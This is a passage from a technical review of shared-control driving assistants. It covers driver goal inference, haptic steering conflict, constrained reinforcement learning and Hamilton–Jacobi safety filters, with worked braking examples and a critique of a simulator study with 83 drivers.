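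The turn signal made such a difference because the driver was stating the goal, so the system didn't have to infer it. Wang and colleagues' assistant also relies on the driver to signal a lane change. They tested it with seven drivers in a simulator, against two other ways of sharing the steering. Their measure of conflict was 2.4 for their approach, 6.3 for a rule based on the driver's ability and involvement, and 7.8 for fixed authority.

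That measure needs some care. It is the average difference between the driver's steering angle and the angle the car executes. With blending, the difference works out as

$$|u-u_d|=\lambda\,|u_a-u_d|$$

so the score falls when the assistant agrees with the driver, but also when the assistant has little authority. Unassisted driving would score zero. The approach also learned its authority rule from a reward that penalised this same difference.

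The figures for physical effort are more persuasive. Effort, calculated from how far and how fast drivers turned the wheel, averaged 6.1 with the new approach, 9.4 in manual driving, and 16.3 and 19.8 with the two alternatives, so poorly matched help made drivers work harder than no help. But the experiment doesn't show how much knowing the goal helped, because the new approach also adjusted its authority to the driver's state.

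### Goals without a fixed list

Someone steering a wheelchair through a crowded room isn't choosing from a short list of manoeuvres. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, therefore let the goal be a point two metres away in whatever direction the user seems to want. The software reads only the joystick's steering angle, 20 times a second, and updates the direction of the goal relative to the chair:

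$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+K(u_t)\,\Delta t-\omega\,\Delta t$$

$K(u_t)$ converts the joystick angle $u_t$ into a turning rate, $\omega$ is the rate at which the chair is already turning, and $\Delta t$ is the time between updates. If the user holds the joystick at an angle that converts to 30 degrees a second, the goal moves 30 degrees to the side in one second. As the chair turns towards the goal, the angle between them shrinks.

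If that point falls on or near an obstacle, the software shifts it towards free space, taking into account the direction of the user's recent goals. A motion planner then drives the chair to the adjusted point. Jiang and colleagues call this goal blending. The joystick always moves the goal, whereas a system that blends commands may give the user's command very little weight near an obstacle.

Twenty students tested both kinds of system by driving a simulated wheelchair through a doorway, following a path marked on the floor that the software could not see. With the doorway clear, the two systems performed about equally well. With two people standing near the door, students had to reverse 2.29 times on average with command blending and 0.12 times with goal blending. The few who reversed with goal blending had all used command blending first, and said they had stepped in early because they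 expected goal blending to fail too.

This is good evidence for goal blending in tight spaces, but the method still needs frequent steering from the user. It would also need substantial changes to work in a car. Jiang and colleagues mention pedals, turn signals and traffic rules. Scale is another problem, because a car travelling at 20 m/s passes a point two metres ahead in a tenth of a second. A goal that close amounts to a direction of travel, and does not distinguish a driver who will follow the lorry from one who is waiting for a gap.

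*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes goals in words instead of using a fixed list. It uses OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text. When the driver intervenes, software turns the steering, pedal positions and speed into short descriptions, such as "strong" braking. The model receives these with three camera images from the past second, information about the driver's attention, and the automated planner's plan. It infers what the driver probably intends, then chooses the driver's plan, the planner's, or a combination.

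In one example, the driver braked hard and glanced left as a fire engine approached, and the model inferred that the driver meant to give way. However, the car can respond only with a limited set of prepared movements, such as slowing down or changing lanes, so there are many more possible goals than responses.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system's judgement in simulated situations with a scripted driver whose plans were correct 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The system never rejected a correct plan, and its accuracy was 100, 93 and 90 per cent respectively, against about 60 per cent for a set of fixed rules. With the least reliable driver, one in five of the plans it accepted was wrong. These last figures don't quite fit the stated 25 per cent, because a system that accepts every correct plan can have 90 per cent accuracy and one wrong acceptance in five only if the driver is right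 40 per cent of the time.

In a survey with 38 responses, people agreed with the system's decision in 92 per cent of cases. They were judging still images and written descriptions, which is much easier than driving a car that acts on the system's interpretation. On the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, adding the system and human input to an automated planner cut the collision rate from 46.1 to 38.9 per cent. The baseline was the planner alone, so the improvement includes the benefit of having human input at all. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive tests with live drivers to future work.

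### An assistant trained on simulated racing drivers

*Dreaming to Assist* comes closer to measuring what goal inference adds, because it compares Dream2Assist, an assistant for racing drivers that infers the driver's goal, with a similar assistant that does not.

The researchers first had 48 participants race in a simulator against recorded opponents, on a straight and on a section with sharp bends. Participants said they had tried to overtake in 89 per cent of trials, but they succeeded in only 70 per cent, and nearly half of the trials included a collision. There was clearly room for help, although the goal was often easy to guess. An assistant that always assumed the driver wanted to pass would have been right in 89 per cent of trials.

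The 48 drivers overtook on the left about as often as on the right, and only six showed a statistically significant preference for one side. Most drivers therefore seem to choose a side based on the situation rather than a lasting preference.

The drivers who tested the assistant were all simulated. The researchers trained separate drivers to pass the opponent, stay behind it, keep to its left or keep to its right. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They saved copies at different stages of training, from early ones that drove badly to later ones that drove well, so each goal had drivers with a range of abilities.

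Dream2Assist learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the car and driver will behave. The model combines a memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far with a compact summary $z_t$ of the present, which it computes from the current measurements $x_t$:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat y_t\sim p(\hat y_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and $\hat y_t$ is the predicted goal. The measurements include the car's speed, position and tyre slip, the edges of the track, and the driver's steering and pedal inputs. The model is trained with the correct goal as a label, so it learns which patterns go with which goal. Its memory roughly replaces the Bayes update, without an explicit model of how drivers choose their inputs.

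The assistant then learns to act by practising on sequences that the world model generates. In the main experiments its reward was

$$r_t=r^{\text{task}}_t-\lVert a^A_t\rVert+\hat r^*_t(\hat y_t)$$

The first term rewards finishing and penalises collisions and leaving the track. The second penalises large corrections $a^A_t$. The third uses the world model of an expert driver who has the predicted goal to estimate how good the present situation and action are for that goal. If the prediction is wrong, this term rewards helping with the wrong goal. The car adds the assistant's steering and acceleration to the driver's and limits the total to the available range.

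### Large gains on the bends, with wide variation

The comparison assistant, Dreamer, also had a world model but no goal predictor and no reward for helping with a particular goal. The table shows the average change each assistant made for five imperfect simulated drivers, compared with the same drivers unassisted. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Section and driver's goal | Progress with goal inference (m) | Progress without it (m) | Collisions with goal inference | Collisions without it |
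|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bends, pass | +71.8 ± 43.9 | −11.3 ± 13.6 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Bends, stay behind | +60.5 ± 49.7 | −21.1 ± 68.6 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Bends, left | +54.8 ± 60.4 | +21.8 ± 28.7 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Bends, right | +27.2 ± 23.1 | +10.0 ± 17.9 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight, pass | +6.0 ± 9.1 | −0.7 ± 4.6 | −0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight, stay behind | +57.8 ± 36.4 | −6.1 ± 17.5 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.2 |
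| Straight, left | +5.0 ± 5.0 | +10.8 ± 7.3 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Straight, right | −1.1 ± 31.9 | −1.1 ± 6.2 | +0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

On the hairpin, a 960-metre section with bends, drivers who wanted to pass got 71.8 metres further with Dream2Assist than they did unassisted, and 11.3 metres less far with Dreamer. Dream2Assist had a higher average than Dreamer for all four goals on the hairpin, but the results varied so widely that some drivers must have gained far less than others. On the straight, it had a large advantage only with drivers who wanted to stay behind.

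Dream2Assist reduced collisions in three of the eight cases and increased them in three, and most of the changes are no larger than their standard deviations. Each simulated driver had a reward that measured success at its goal, and Dream2Assist raised the average reward in only four of the eight cases. The average reward fell by 1.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3, even for the drivers who got 71.8 metres further round the track.

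Some of Dream2Assist's advantage may come from intervening more. With passing drivers on the bends, its corrections averaged 0.7, compared with 0.2 for Dreamer. Dream2Assist also had an expert's estimate of what was good for each goal. A fairer test of inference alone would give both assistants that estimate and tune them to intervene about equally.

Dream2Assist made near-perfect drivers perform worse when they were trying to pass on the bends, reducing their progress, speed and reward and increasing collisions. The likely remedy is to intervene less when the driver is already doing well, which requires estimating the driver's skill as well as their goal.

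Another experiment shows that accurately inferring the driver's goal can help little by itself, since an assistant must also work out when to brake for the next bend. The researchers trained an assistant that used the last 16 frames of driving, about 1.5 seconds, instead of the recurrent world model. It distinguished passing from staying behind with an F1 score of 98 per cent, a measure that combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of true cases found. But it regularly steered drivers off the track and performed far worse than Dream2Assist.

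A third kind of assistant, which learned by imitation, failed in the opposite way. It sometimes barely moved because it was caught between helping drivers go left and helping them go right. It clearly needed some way to separate the two goals.

The drivers in all of these runs had fixed goals, though the researchers also tested goals that changed partway through. The opponents were recordings that could not react to being overtaken. The researchers say they have not yet tested the assistant with real drivers, who may resist its corrections.

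### When driver and assistant steer against each other

Drivers steer against the assistant even when it has the right goal. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, asked 16 people to drive round simulated bends at 24 m/s. The driver and the assistant shared the goal of staying on the road. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the driver's and the assistant's torques on the wheel pointed in opposite directions.

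The older of their two assistants corrected predicted departures from the middle of the road. The newer one followed a path based on how the participants themselves had driven, and supplied some of the steering for each bend before any error appeared. Conflicts fell by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2. Ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not improve significantly, so drivers may not value reduced conflict as much as engineers expect.

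Drivers had fewer conflicts with the newer assistant on left-hand bends than on right-hand ones, even though its path matched the participants' average less closely there (within 0.17 metres, compared with 0.04 metres on right-hand bends). How exactly the assistant copied the average driver was therefore not the most important factor. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the left-hand path happened to let drivers start cutting the corner as they wanted, and that drivers then accepted the guidance for the rest of the bend. Timing can also cause conflict. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, only the version that combined strong torque with a four-second lane change made drivers work harder than in manual driving.

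Misplaced help does much more harm in an emergency. Mulder and Abbink (2011), in *Correct and Faulty Driver Support from Shared Haptic Control During Evasive Maneuvers*, tested drivers in a simulator who had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. Unassisted drivers hit it 21.2 per cent of the time. Steering support reduced this to 15.2 per cent when it worked, but raised it to 64.7 per cent when it malfunctioned. Under full automation the same failure would have caused a collision every time, so being able to overpower the motor let about a third of the drivers avoid one.

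The fault in that experiment was a malfunction and not a wrong inference, but a driver facing either has to overcome unwanted steering. On these figures, support that failed in a fraction $q$ of emergencies would do more harm than good when

$$15.2(1-q)+64.7q>21.2$$

which happens once $q$ exceeds about 12 per cent. An assistant's accuracy in ordinary driving is a poor guide to whether it would stay below that limit, because emergencies are exactly when drivers do things they have given no sign of. A driver who suddenly swerves to avoid the lorry may have spent the previous three seconds looking like someone who wants to stay in the lane. With a system like Yan and colleagues', the swerve could begin against a motor that is still holding the car there.

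## How can a system prevent collisions without knowing the driver's goal?

A system can work out what the car must not do and leave the rest to the driver, as Anderson (2013) proposes in *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*. Because it never infers a goal, it cannot act on the wrong one, which Anderson argues matters most in emergencies. Some assistants take more control the surer they are of the driver's goal, so they take less when the driver does something unexpected. If the driver has missed a hazard and carries on, such an assistant can infer the goal correctly and still help the driver towards a crash.

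### From a hidden goal to a constrained MDP

Schaff and Walter use the same requirements for every goal, so their assistant needs no belief over goals, and the POMDP becomes a constrained MDP. The MDP's state combines the situation on the road with the driver's current input.

This is partly an approximation, because the goal still influences what the driver does. Suppose two drivers behind the lorry lift off the accelerator, one to follow it and the other to check the mirrors before overtaking. The state is the same for both, so the assistant has to choose a correction that suits the average of what they would do next.

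Schaff and Walter minimise the average correction while keeping the general return $J$ above a floor $d$. Suppose each crash has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the floor is −0.02, or two crashes in 100 drives. An assistant might choose among three policies:

| Policy | Average correction | Crashes per 100 drives | Return $J$ | Above the floor? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | −0.20 | No |
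| Correct only in danger | 0.1 | 1 | −0.01 | Yes |
| Keep the car stationary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

An assistant that only had to stay above the floor could keep the car stationary. Minimising the correction selects the middle policy.

An algorithm cannot list every policy like this, so Schaff and Walter turn the floor into a price. They write the problem as a Lagrangian, a standard way of folding a constraint into the quantity to be optimised:

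$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big]+\mu\,\big(d-J(\pi_r)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $a_r$ is the assistant's correction, $\pi_r$ is its policy and $\mu$ is the penalty weight on falling short of the floor. When $\mu=0$, doing nothing has the lowest total, but it misses the floor by 0.18, so training raises $\mu$. Once $\mu$ passes about 0.53, correcting only in danger has a lower total than doing nothing. That policy is above the floor, so training lowers $\mu$ again. Keeping the car stationary would have the lowest total only if $\mu$ rose above 80.

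In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier $\mu$. It gives the size of the correction a weight of $1/(1+\mu)$ and the general reward a weight of $\mu/(1+\mu)$. At $\mu=9$, nine-tenths of the weight is on keeping the general reward above its floor.

Schaff and Walter worked with simulated spacecraft and drones. Training their assistant took 100 million steps, far too many for a person to sit through, so they recorded novices at the controls and trained a neural network to imitate each one. The assistant practised with these imitators, switching between them at random. Their poor flying was useful because an assistant learns little about preventing crashes from a pilot who never comes close to one.

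### The states from which a crash is still avoidable

The method needs stand-in drivers because its constraint is an average over what drivers do. A safety filter can work without them because it checks whether the car could still avoid a crash if the assistant took over completely, which does not depend on the driver.

Lidard and colleagues built a filter for a racing simulator and set out its mathematics in *Safety with Agency* (2025). They begin with a margin $m(x)$, which in racing is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. The failure set contains every state with a negative margin, meaning the car has left the track or hit something.

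Staying out of the failure set now is not enough, because a car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not crashed yet but certainly will. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some sequence of controls can avoid failure indefinitely. A safety value function $V$ measures how far inside this set the car is. It is the smallest margin the car will ever have if the assistant controls it as well as possible from now on:

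$$V(x)=\max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ m(x_t)$$

If $V(x)$ is zero or more, the state is in the safe set. Because $V(x)$ takes the minimum over time, good driving at other times can't make up for the worst moment, as it could in the ordinary return of an MDP, which adds up rewards.

Engineers compute $V$ by working backwards, in what they call Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. If command $u$ takes the car from state $x$ to state $f(x,u)$, then

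$$Q(x,u)=\min\big\{m(x),\,V(f(x,u))\big\},\qquad V(x)=\max_u Q(x,u)$$

$Q(x,u)$ is the smallest margin the car will have if it executes $u$ now and the best commands afterwards. Unlike $Q_g$ in the model of how drivers choose their inputs, it does not depend on a goal.

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Stopping takes $20^2/(2\times 8)=25$ metres. If braking is the only way out, then at this speed

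$$V=\text{distance to the obstacle}-25\text{ m}$$

At 35 metres, $V$ is 10 metres, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. At 20 metres, $V$ is −5 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

### Braking at the last moment or easing off earlier

The simplest filter leaves the driver in full control while $V$ is positive and switches to the best emergency command when $V$ reaches zero. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter. In the example, it does nothing until the obstacle is 25 metres away and then brakes fully. No filter could keep the car safe and give the driver more freedom, but this one intervenes suddenly and overrides the driver's steering as well as the braking.

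In practice, even this filter needs a safety margin. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels two metres between checks. $V$ could fall from one metre at one check, which leaves the driver in control, to minus one metre at the next, when it is too late to stop.

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a gentler version, which at the boundary selects the safe command closest to the driver's instead of the best emergency command. With the obstacle 25 metres ahead, the filter must still brake fully to stop the car in time, but it can leave the driver's steering unchanged if steering doesn't affect safety.

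To brake more gradually, a filter has to start before the boundary. It could do this by never letting $V$ fall, but then a driver could not approach anything, even from 200 metres away. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes this conservatism as the reason why engineers usually activate such filters only near the boundary. A barrier-type filter instead limits how fast $V$ can fall. Oh and colleagues' version chooses the command $u$ closest to the driver's command $u_d$ that meets this limit:

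$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_d\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x)$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is a design parameter with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, not the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, the car's safety value may fall by at most a tenth of its current level in one step.

Suppose the sensors detect the obstacle at 35 metres while the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the filter acts every 0.1 seconds. $V$ is 10 metres, so after the next step it must be at least 9. Without braking, the car would travel two metres and $V$ would drop to 8. Full braking would keep $V$ at 10, because each metre the car travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre. The filter therefore brakes at about 4 m/s², half the maximum, which brings $V$ to 9.

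The setting has a large effect on when the filter acts. These figures are for a driver who would otherwise hold 20 m/s:

| $\gamma$ | Distance at which braking begins | Braking at 35 m | Braking at 30 m |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 27 m | none | none |
| 0.7 | 32 m | none | 2 m/s² |
| 0.9 | 45 m | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 0.95 | 65 m | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² |

The last two columns assume that the car is still at full speed when it reaches that distance. If the filter has been active since 45 metres with $\gamma=0.9$, the car is already slowing by then. Its braking builds gradually and peaks between 6 and 7 m/s², below the maximum.

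The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the length of the time step. Oh and colleagues used 0.7 with a filter that acted 30 times a second. At that rate, a filter in the braking example would begin to intervene at about 27 metres instead of 32, because the limit allows $V$ to shrink by up to 30 per cent every thirtieth of a second.

They chose 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, and tested ten settings from 0 to 0.9 with an automated driver. Higher settings made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more. A score that weighted three measures equally was best at 0.7. Two of the measures were of smoothness and one was of how much the filter changed the commands, so a designer who cared more about leaving the driver in control might well choose a lower setting.

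### Why the filter never runs out of safe commands

The choice of $\gamma$ affects comfort and control but, in theory, not safety. If the car is in the safe set, $V(x)$ is at least zero. The best emergency command has $Q(x,u)=V(x)$, which is at least $\gamma V(x)$, so at least one command always meets the limit. Any command that meets it has $Q(x,u)\ge 0$. Since $Q$ is never greater than the next state's value, the next state is also in the safe set, and the same argument applies there. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

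The argument depends on the car starting inside the safe set. If the obstacle first appears at 20 metres, $V$ is −5 metres and $\gamma V$ is −4.5 with $\gamma=0.9$. The best command has $Q=-5$, which is below −4.5, so no command meets the limit. The filter can only brake as hard as possible to reduce the impact speed.

Oh and colleagues' condition is an example of a control barrier function. Such a function is positive inside a chosen region, and a filter keeps the system in that region by limiting how fast the function can decrease. Designers can also write these functions by hand, but the resulting region may be smaller than the full safe set. In the example, a designer who cautiously assumes braking of 5 m/s² would put the boundary at 40 metres. The car would be safe, but the filter would keep drivers out of 15 metres of road from which they could still stop in time. *Tunable Real-Time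 Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead builds the function from a region that other methods have already shown the system can stay inside. Its filter has one setting for how early to intervene.

### Swerving, and what other drivers might do

A car can often steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s must move two metres sideways to clear an obstacle, and its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s². The move takes about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels about 14 metres. Stopping would take 25 metres, so swerving extends the safe set to include positions between about 14 and 25 metres from the obstacle. Below about 11 m/s, swerving doesn't extend the set, because braking takes less distance.

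A filter that considers only braking would brake fully at 25 metres even if the driver was about to steer safely around the obstacle. But the driver can steer around it only if the space beside it is clear. Anderson points out that simple estimates of this kind ignore the room the car needs to straighten up afterwards and any other vehicle it would meet there.

The safe set also depends on what other road users might do. If a car at 20 m/s is behind a lorry holding a steady 15 m/s, the car needs a gap of 1.6 metres to avoid a collision by braking at 8 m/s². If the lorry might brake equally hard at any moment, the car needs about 11 metres.

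A filter that assumes the worst of every other driver quickly becomes impractical. Oh and colleagues deliberately did not train their filter against hostile opponents, because such an opponent could always swerve into a car alongside, and a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible. Their filter allows drivers to race side by side, but it can't absolutely guarantee that they won't collide.

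### Learning the value function

For a car and one stationary obstacle, a short formula gives $V$. For a more realistic car, a computer can divide the possible states into a grid and repeat the backward calculation until the values stop changing. A grid with 50 points for each of six quantities, such as position, speed and heading, has about 16 billion points. Oh and colleagues report that even the best such methods handle at most six quantities, whereas their racing filter takes 133 numbers as input at each step.

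They therefore trained a neural network to estimate $Q$ by reinforcement learning, using a slightly discounted form of the equation for $Q$. The simulator puts a car back on the track at a standstill, where it is perfectly safe and there is little to learn. So before training began, an automated driver brought the car up to speed, and a second stage often pushed it towards danger with random or deliberately bad commands. Training took more than three weeks.

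The network was not accurate enough to use exactly as the theory describes. Searching all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's that met the limit did not keep the car safe enough. The researchers got much better results by also using a second network, which had learned the best emergency command. The filter tries 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the emergency one, and picks the one closest to the driver's that meets the limit.

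This makes the working filter a form of blending. Every command on that line is a weighted average of the driver's command and the emergency command, and the filter gives the emergency command the smallest weight $\lambda$ that satisfies the constraint. The correction may still be larger than necessary. If light braking alone would be enough but the emergency command combines braking with steering, the filter applies some of both.

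### Planning a few seconds ahead

An assistant with a model of how the car moves can plan directly, without computing $V$ beforehand. *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) uses a receding-horizon planner. It plans about nine seconds of steering and acceleration, executes only the first command, then plans again from the new position. It repeats this at least ten times a second.

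The planner has to stay close to what the driver wants without knowing what that will be in nine seconds' time. Schwarting and colleagues deal with this by using only the driver's current steering and acceleration, and making them count for less further into the plan. At $t$ seconds ahead, the cost is

$$500\,w(t)\,J_{\text{driver}}+\big(1-w(t)\big)J_{\text{path}},\qquad w(t)=10^{-2t}$$

$J_{\text{driver}}$ measures the departure from the driver's current input. $J_{\text{path}}$ favours smooth driving, staying near the middle of the lane and making progress along the road. For the command the car is about to execute, $J_{\text{driver}}$ has a weight of 500 and $J_{\text{path}}$ has a weight of 0. One second ahead, the weights are 5 and about 1, and after two seconds the driver's input hardly matters.

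The progress term assumes something about what drivers want, but it has little influence on the command the car executes. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, an earlier version of the work by Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, describes a case in which the driver waited at a junction longer than necessary and the car stayed where it was.

For safety, the whole plan must keep the car within the road's edges and outside an ellipse around every other vehicle. The ellipses are larger for later points in the plan because predictions become less reliable with time. In one example, the planner would have merged in front of another vehicle if it had treated its prediction as certain, but it did not merge once it accounted for the uncertainty. The limit on collision risk applies separately to each moment and each vehicle, so the risk over a whole journey can exceed that limit.

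Schwarting and colleagues simulated 100 traffic scenarios in which they deliberately gave the car dangerous commands, and it never crashed. But they guarantee safety only up to the planning horizon, and only if the computer finds a plan. They have not proved recursive feasibility, so a safe plan now does not guarantee another at the next step.

This can fail if the horizon is too short. Suppose a planner looks only 1.5 seconds ahead and always chooses the gentlest steady braking that avoids a collision within that time. At 20 m/s, it does nothing until the obstacle is 30 metres away. The car could still stop in time, but the planner brakes only gently at first because that is enough to put off the collision for another 1.5 seconds. By the time the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car is still doing 16 m/s and needs 16 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s, although every earlier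 plan was free of collisions. A nine-second horizon avoids this particular failure because a car at 20 m/s can stop in 2.5 seconds, so the plan can include the whole stop.

*Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) describes a system that uses a graphics processor to simulate more than 10,000 possible commands at each step. It predicts where each command would take the vehicle, discards those that lead to danger, and executes the remaining command closest to the driver's. The system doesn't need to know the driver's goal, and it learns a model of the vehicle's motion from data rather than relying on a known formula. But each prediction holds one command constant over the whole horizon, so the system can wrongly predict that a driver who steers sharply for a moment, intending to straighten up, will leave the road.

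### Keeping to one side of each obstacle

Both of these methods predict individual paths. *Constraint-Based Planning and Control for Safe, Semi-Autonomous Operation of Vehicles* (Anderson, Karumanchi and Iagnemma, 2012) describes a method that instead chooses a corridor and leaves the driver free to take any path inside it. The paths in a corridor are homotopic, meaning that one can be bent into another without crossing an obstacle. Passing an obstacle on the left puts the car in a different corridor from passing it on the right, so two obstacles give at least four corridors.

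To find the corridors, the software divides the open space between obstacles into triangles. A chain of neighbouring triangles from the car to the far edge of what the sensors can see forms a corridor. The software gives each chain a score and chooses the lowest:

$$\sum_i\left(k_L L_i+\frac{k_W}{\min(w_{i-1},w_i)}+k_\phi\,\phi_{i-1,i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the distance across a triangle, $w_i$ is its width, and $\phi_{i-1,i}$ is how sharply the corridor turns between one triangle and the next. The constants $k$ set the weight of each. In a simulation at 20 m/s, the shortest corridor passed the obstacles on one side, but the software chose the other side because it was wider and needed less steering.

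The assistant then calculates the most stable path through the corridor and uses it to measure the threat. If even this path would bring the front tyres close to the point where they start to slide, the threat is high. The car executes

$$u=\lambda(\Phi)\,u_a+\big(1-\lambda(\Phi)\big)u_d$$

where $\Phi$ is the threat, $u_a$ is the steering for the most stable path and $u_d$ is the driver's steering. This is ordinary blending, with an arbitration rule that depends on danger instead of confidence about the goal. At low threat the driver has nearly full control, and at high threat the assistant does. In their field tests, Anderson and colleagues also turned the difference between the two steering angles into a torque on the wheel, so that the driver could feel which way the assistant was steering and how urgently.

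Blending weakens the guarantee because the average of a safe command and an unsafe one may be unsafe. The design relies on the threat rising early enough for the assistant to gain control.

The assistant also selects the corridor without accounting for which side the driver prefers. If the driver wanted to pass on the narrower side, the car would steer increasingly towards the other one. The choice of corridor then works somewhat like a goal, even though the assistant never infers the driver's goal.

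### How strong are the guarantees?

An assistant can meet a minimum expected return and still crash occasionally. Minimising corrections makes such crashes more likely, because preventing the last few takes extra intervention. The crashes may also be concentrated in one situation, since an assistant that always crashed at one unusual kind of junction but was safe everywhere else could still meet the minimum. In Schaff and Walter's best result with a simulated lander, 1.5 per cent of runs still included crashes.

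A stricter floor would help, but the algorithm can only estimate the average from a limited number of practice runs. Even after a thousand runs without a crash, the true crash rate could be about three in a thousand.

A filter with an exact safe set prevents all crashes from any state inside that set, however badly the driver behaves, but only while its assumptions hold. If the road is wet and the brakes can provide only 5 m/s², the car in the braking example needs 40 metres to stop. A last-resort filter designed for 8 m/s² would not brake until the obstacle was 25 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 12 m/s. Anderson's methods also assume that the assistant has the obstacles' positions. In the field tests, the sensors sometimes lost track of nearby obstacles in a blind spot, and the vehicle hit them.

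A learned value function adds its own errors. If it overestimates $V$ by two metres, a last-resort filter does not brake until the car is 23 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at nearly 6 m/s, even on a dry road. Underestimating by the same amount only makes the filter brake two metres early. Oh and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the learned function being valid. They mention statistical tests and mathematical verification as ways to check this but did not apply them to their filter, so the evidence for its safety comes from its performance with human drivers.

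## How well does goal-independent protection work with real drivers?

Oh and colleagues tested their racing filter with 83 drivers in a simulator. They compared it with a last-resort filter, which intervenes only at the edge of the safe set.

### Eighty-three drivers at a simulated Silverstone

The participants came from the researchers' university and were unpaid. The average participant had driven a car but never raced one. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar experience: 29 people drove with the researchers' own, gentler filter, 29 with the last-resort filter, and 25 with no filter.

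All participants drove a BMW racing car round the Silverstone circuit against a less powerful Mazda, which gave them a reason to overtake. They drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with one of two filters or none, depending on their group, then for five more minutes without help. The researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance in the second session, so that expecting help would affect each group equally. Both filters used the same learned value function, so they detected danger equally well but intervened differently. Arrows on the screen showed drivers how the filter was changing their steering and pedal inputs.

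Drivers with the gentler filter almost never left the track or hit the other car. They had significantly fewer of these failures than unassisted drivers, and left the track significantly less often. Drivers with the last-resort filter had slightly more failures than those with the gentler one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Drivers with the gentler filter also collided with the Mazda less often than either of the other groups, but neither difference was significant. One reason may be that the researchers had not trained the filter against hostile opponents. Another is that drivers often tried to overtake in unsuitable places, carried too much speed and ran off the track, which may have kept collisions low in the unassisted group. The study is therefore good evidence that the filter keeps inexperienced drivers on a racetrack, but much weaker evidence that it protects them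 from other vehicles.

The conditions also favoured the filter. It had trained on this circuit in this car, the simulated weather was ideal, and the game supplied the positions of the track edges and the opponent. A filter on a public road would have to get that information from sensors.

### More frequent corrections, but smaller ones

The gentler filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 per cent of the time against 19.7 per cent), but its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305. The size of a correction is the combined change to steering, accelerator and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the steering from fully left to fully right would count as 2.

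The plots of these corrections include the moments when the filter did nothing. If the averages also include those moments, the average correction during an intervention was about 0.61 with the gentler filter ($0.184/0.303$) and 1.55 with the last-resort one ($0.305/0.197$). If the averages cover only the interventions, the two filters changed the driver's inputs by about the same total amount, but the gentler one spread its changes over more time.

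Drivers with the gentler filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and found the drive smoother. The car's recorded motion was also smoother. The last-resort group felt less in control in the second session than in the first. The unassisted group gave the highest ratings for control and smoothness, but they were not significantly higher than those of the group with the gentler filter.

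The study by Oh and colleagues had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of control. Their conclusion that the filter does not compromise control or comfort compared with having no filter is therefore a little too strong.

Drivers with the gentler filter were significantly more satisfied than those in either of the other groups. Drivers rated how happy they were with the race, so staying on the track could have raised their ratings. But the two filters had similar failure rates, which suggests that people also valued the gentler filter's smaller corrections.

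The predictability rating deserves less weight. Drivers with the last-resort filter rated it significantly less predictable than unassisted drivers rated their assistant, even though the unassisted drivers didn't have one. The questionnaire measured predictability with two opposite statements, and people's answers to them were barely consistent, with a reliability score of 0.175. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

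### When the help stopped

The third session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the filter. In the second session, both assisted groups had improved their lap times by more than the unassisted group, and only the group with the gentler filter averaged less than three minutes. When the filters were off again, both assisted groups slowed down while the unassisted group continued to improve, which left the assisted groups slightly slower than the unassisted group.

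None of these differences was statistically significant. A lap took about three minutes, so most people could complete only one in the five-minute session. After any failure, the car restarted on the track from a standstill, which meant one mistake could decide a driver's result.

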